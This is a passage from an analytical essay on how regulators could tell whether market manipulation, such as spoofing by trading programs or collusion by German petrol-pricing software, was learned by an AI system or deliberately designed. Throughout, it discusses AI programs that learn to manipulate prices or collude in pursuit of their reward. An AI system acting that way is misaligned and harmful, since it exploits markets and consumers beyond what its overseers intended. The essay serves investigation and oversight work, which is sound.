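| Retraining with one element changed | The spoofing stopped when the program could no longer gain from it |

Retraining is the most persuasive of these, but one run proves little because chance affects what a program learns. Investigators might train 20 copies with the original reward and 20 with an added penalty for moving the price. If 18 of the first group spoofed and only one of the second did, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

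Investigators would have a harder time with a program that learned in the live market, because nobody can run the market again with the same traders. Their best hope would be a complete log of what the program saw, did and earned. They could train new copies on that log, but it would not show how other traders would have reacted to orders the original never placed.

None of this would show that the firm was innocent. A designer who secretly hoped for spoofing could reward the system only for profit and wait for it to learn to spoof, and every retraining run would give the same result as if the designer had been innocent. Establishing the fourth condition for a confirmed case, that nobody specified or knowingly accepted the manipulation, therefore depends heavily on messages and testimony. A lack of incriminating messages is fairly weak evidence of innocence, because people can talk in person.

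Firms may not have kept the records needed to tell whether manipulation was learned. The 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading requires them to record each material change to their software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. An entry for new cancellation code just before the spoofing started would suggest that somebody programmed the spoofing. But the regulation doesn't specifically mention rewards, training logs or saved networks, and a firm that retrains every night may overwrite the old version each time. Delay adds to the problem, because exchanges have to keep order records for only five years, and the Mizuho decision came nine years after the trading.

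### Why tuned manipulation is the hardest to classify

Suppose a developer writes a market-making strategy with one setting for how much larger its bids can be than its offers and another for how soon it cancels the bids after a sale. Both settings have honest uses. A market maker that has sold too many shares posts larger bids to buy some back, and it cancels old bids when the price moves. The developer has a computer try thousands of combinations and keep the most profitable, which turns out to be bids 15 times the size of the offers, canceled 20 milliseconds after a sale. This is close to what Coscia's program did.

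A person wrote all the code that produces the decoys, but nobody explicitly programmed a decoy. The firm's change log would show that an employee entered the two numbers and a manager approved them. The log would look the same if a trader had picked the numbers in order to spoof. Rerunning the search wouldn't show what the developer intended, because it would return the same numbers regardless of intent.

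Whether the manipulation can be attributed to learning depends on what the developer and the manager understood when they accepted the search's result. If the search chose only two numbers, they would struggle to claim they didn't understand them, but people often approve a result because it did well in tests, without picturing the orders it will send. A dishonest trader could also use the search as cover, by allowing a wide range of settings and letting it find a spoofing strategy. With a large neural network, it is at least clear that no one wrote the strategy by hand.

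### The closest precedent: German petrol stations

Academics can't investigate any of this from outside because they lack data on who uses which algorithms. Goldstein gave this as one reason for relying on simulations. The same problem exists in other industries. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) explained in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that information about firms' pricing software is rarely available, though they found a partial way around this for petrol.

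Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. Software that uses AI to set prices became widely available in 2017, but no public list showed which stations bought it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) inferred which stations had adopted it from prices between 2016 and 2018. For each station, they looked for the week of the sharpest change in each of three measures: how often the station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. If at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30% of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017.

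Adopters might have differed from other stations in ways that also affected their margins. A station with a good manager, for example, might both buy the software and earn more. To deal with this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may subsidize new technology, but its decision shouldn't depend on who manages a particular station.

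Margins rose by about 9% on average, but the increase depended on local competition. Stations with no rival in their postal area had no statistically significant gain. In areas with two stations, average margins did not change if only one adopted, but if both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a liter, or about 38%, compared with areas where neither had.

Clark and Ershov (2023) report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that the later version dropped the size of price changes as a measure and added responses to crude oil prices and local weather. That version identified only about 20% of stations as adopters and put the average increase in margins at about 15%. Where every station in a small market had adopted, the increase was still almost 40%. In the published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) again found that margins in markets with two or three stations rose only if all of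 them adopted.

This is good evidence that the software weakened competition. If it had only predicted demand better, a station without rivals or a lone adopter should have gained too. Two other findings in the 2021 version suggest that the programs learned to collude. Margins didn't start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit a long period of learning. Stations also became no more likely to follow a rival's price increase, but more likely to match a price cut immediately, which gives a rival that expects this response little reason to cut its price.

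Even so, the study doesn't prove learned collusion. The researchers never saw the software and inferred its presence from the stations' pricing behavior. Someone could have written a rule to match every price cut immediately. The year-long delay might also have another explanation, such as managers gradually coming to trust the software or the supplier releasing an update.

Two stations might also have bought the same product. Harrington (2024) notes that one supplier, a2i Systems, had sold its software widely in Germany. A shared supplier could coordinate its customers' prices, deliberately or not, even if no program had learned to collude. Clark and Ershov called for a census of petrol-pricing software partly to find out whether competing stations used the same algorithm. They also wrote that they knew of no direct evidence that any of the companies had behaved anticompetitively.

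### What a similar study of trading would need

The method used to study German petrol stations wouldn't work on an exchange without better data. A petrol station that starts using software changes its prices in obvious ways, because a person set them before. Trading firms have used fast algorithms for decades, and replacing a hand-written algorithm with one that learns doesn't necessarily make a firm's orders faster or more frequent. Researchers would have to be told which algorithms learn and when firms started using them.

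They would also need order records that include cancellations and algorithm identifiers. European exchanges already hold these, so a regulator could run the study by asking firms for one more piece of information about each identifier. It could then count sequences that look like spoofing before and after each algorithm began learning.

A comparison group would be essential, because spoof-like sequences also become more common when markets are volatile. Suppose a firm let its program learn in some shares and ran a fixed version in others. In the first group, suspicious sequences rose from 4 to 10 per 10,000 trades, and in the second from 4 to 5. The estimated effect of learning would be:

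(10 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 5 per 10,000 trades

The regulator would have to check that nobody had rewritten the order-placing code at the same time. Otherwise, like the petrol researchers, it would see a clear change in behavior but be unable to tell whether a program had learned the new behavior or a person had written it.

The number of firms is another difficulty. Germany has thousands of petrol stations in many separate local markets, so the researchers could compare many small experiments. But only a few trading firms may run systems capable of learning to spoof, and they all trade against one another in the same order books. With so few firms, a regulator would probably learn more by visiting each one and retraining its program than by comparing averages.
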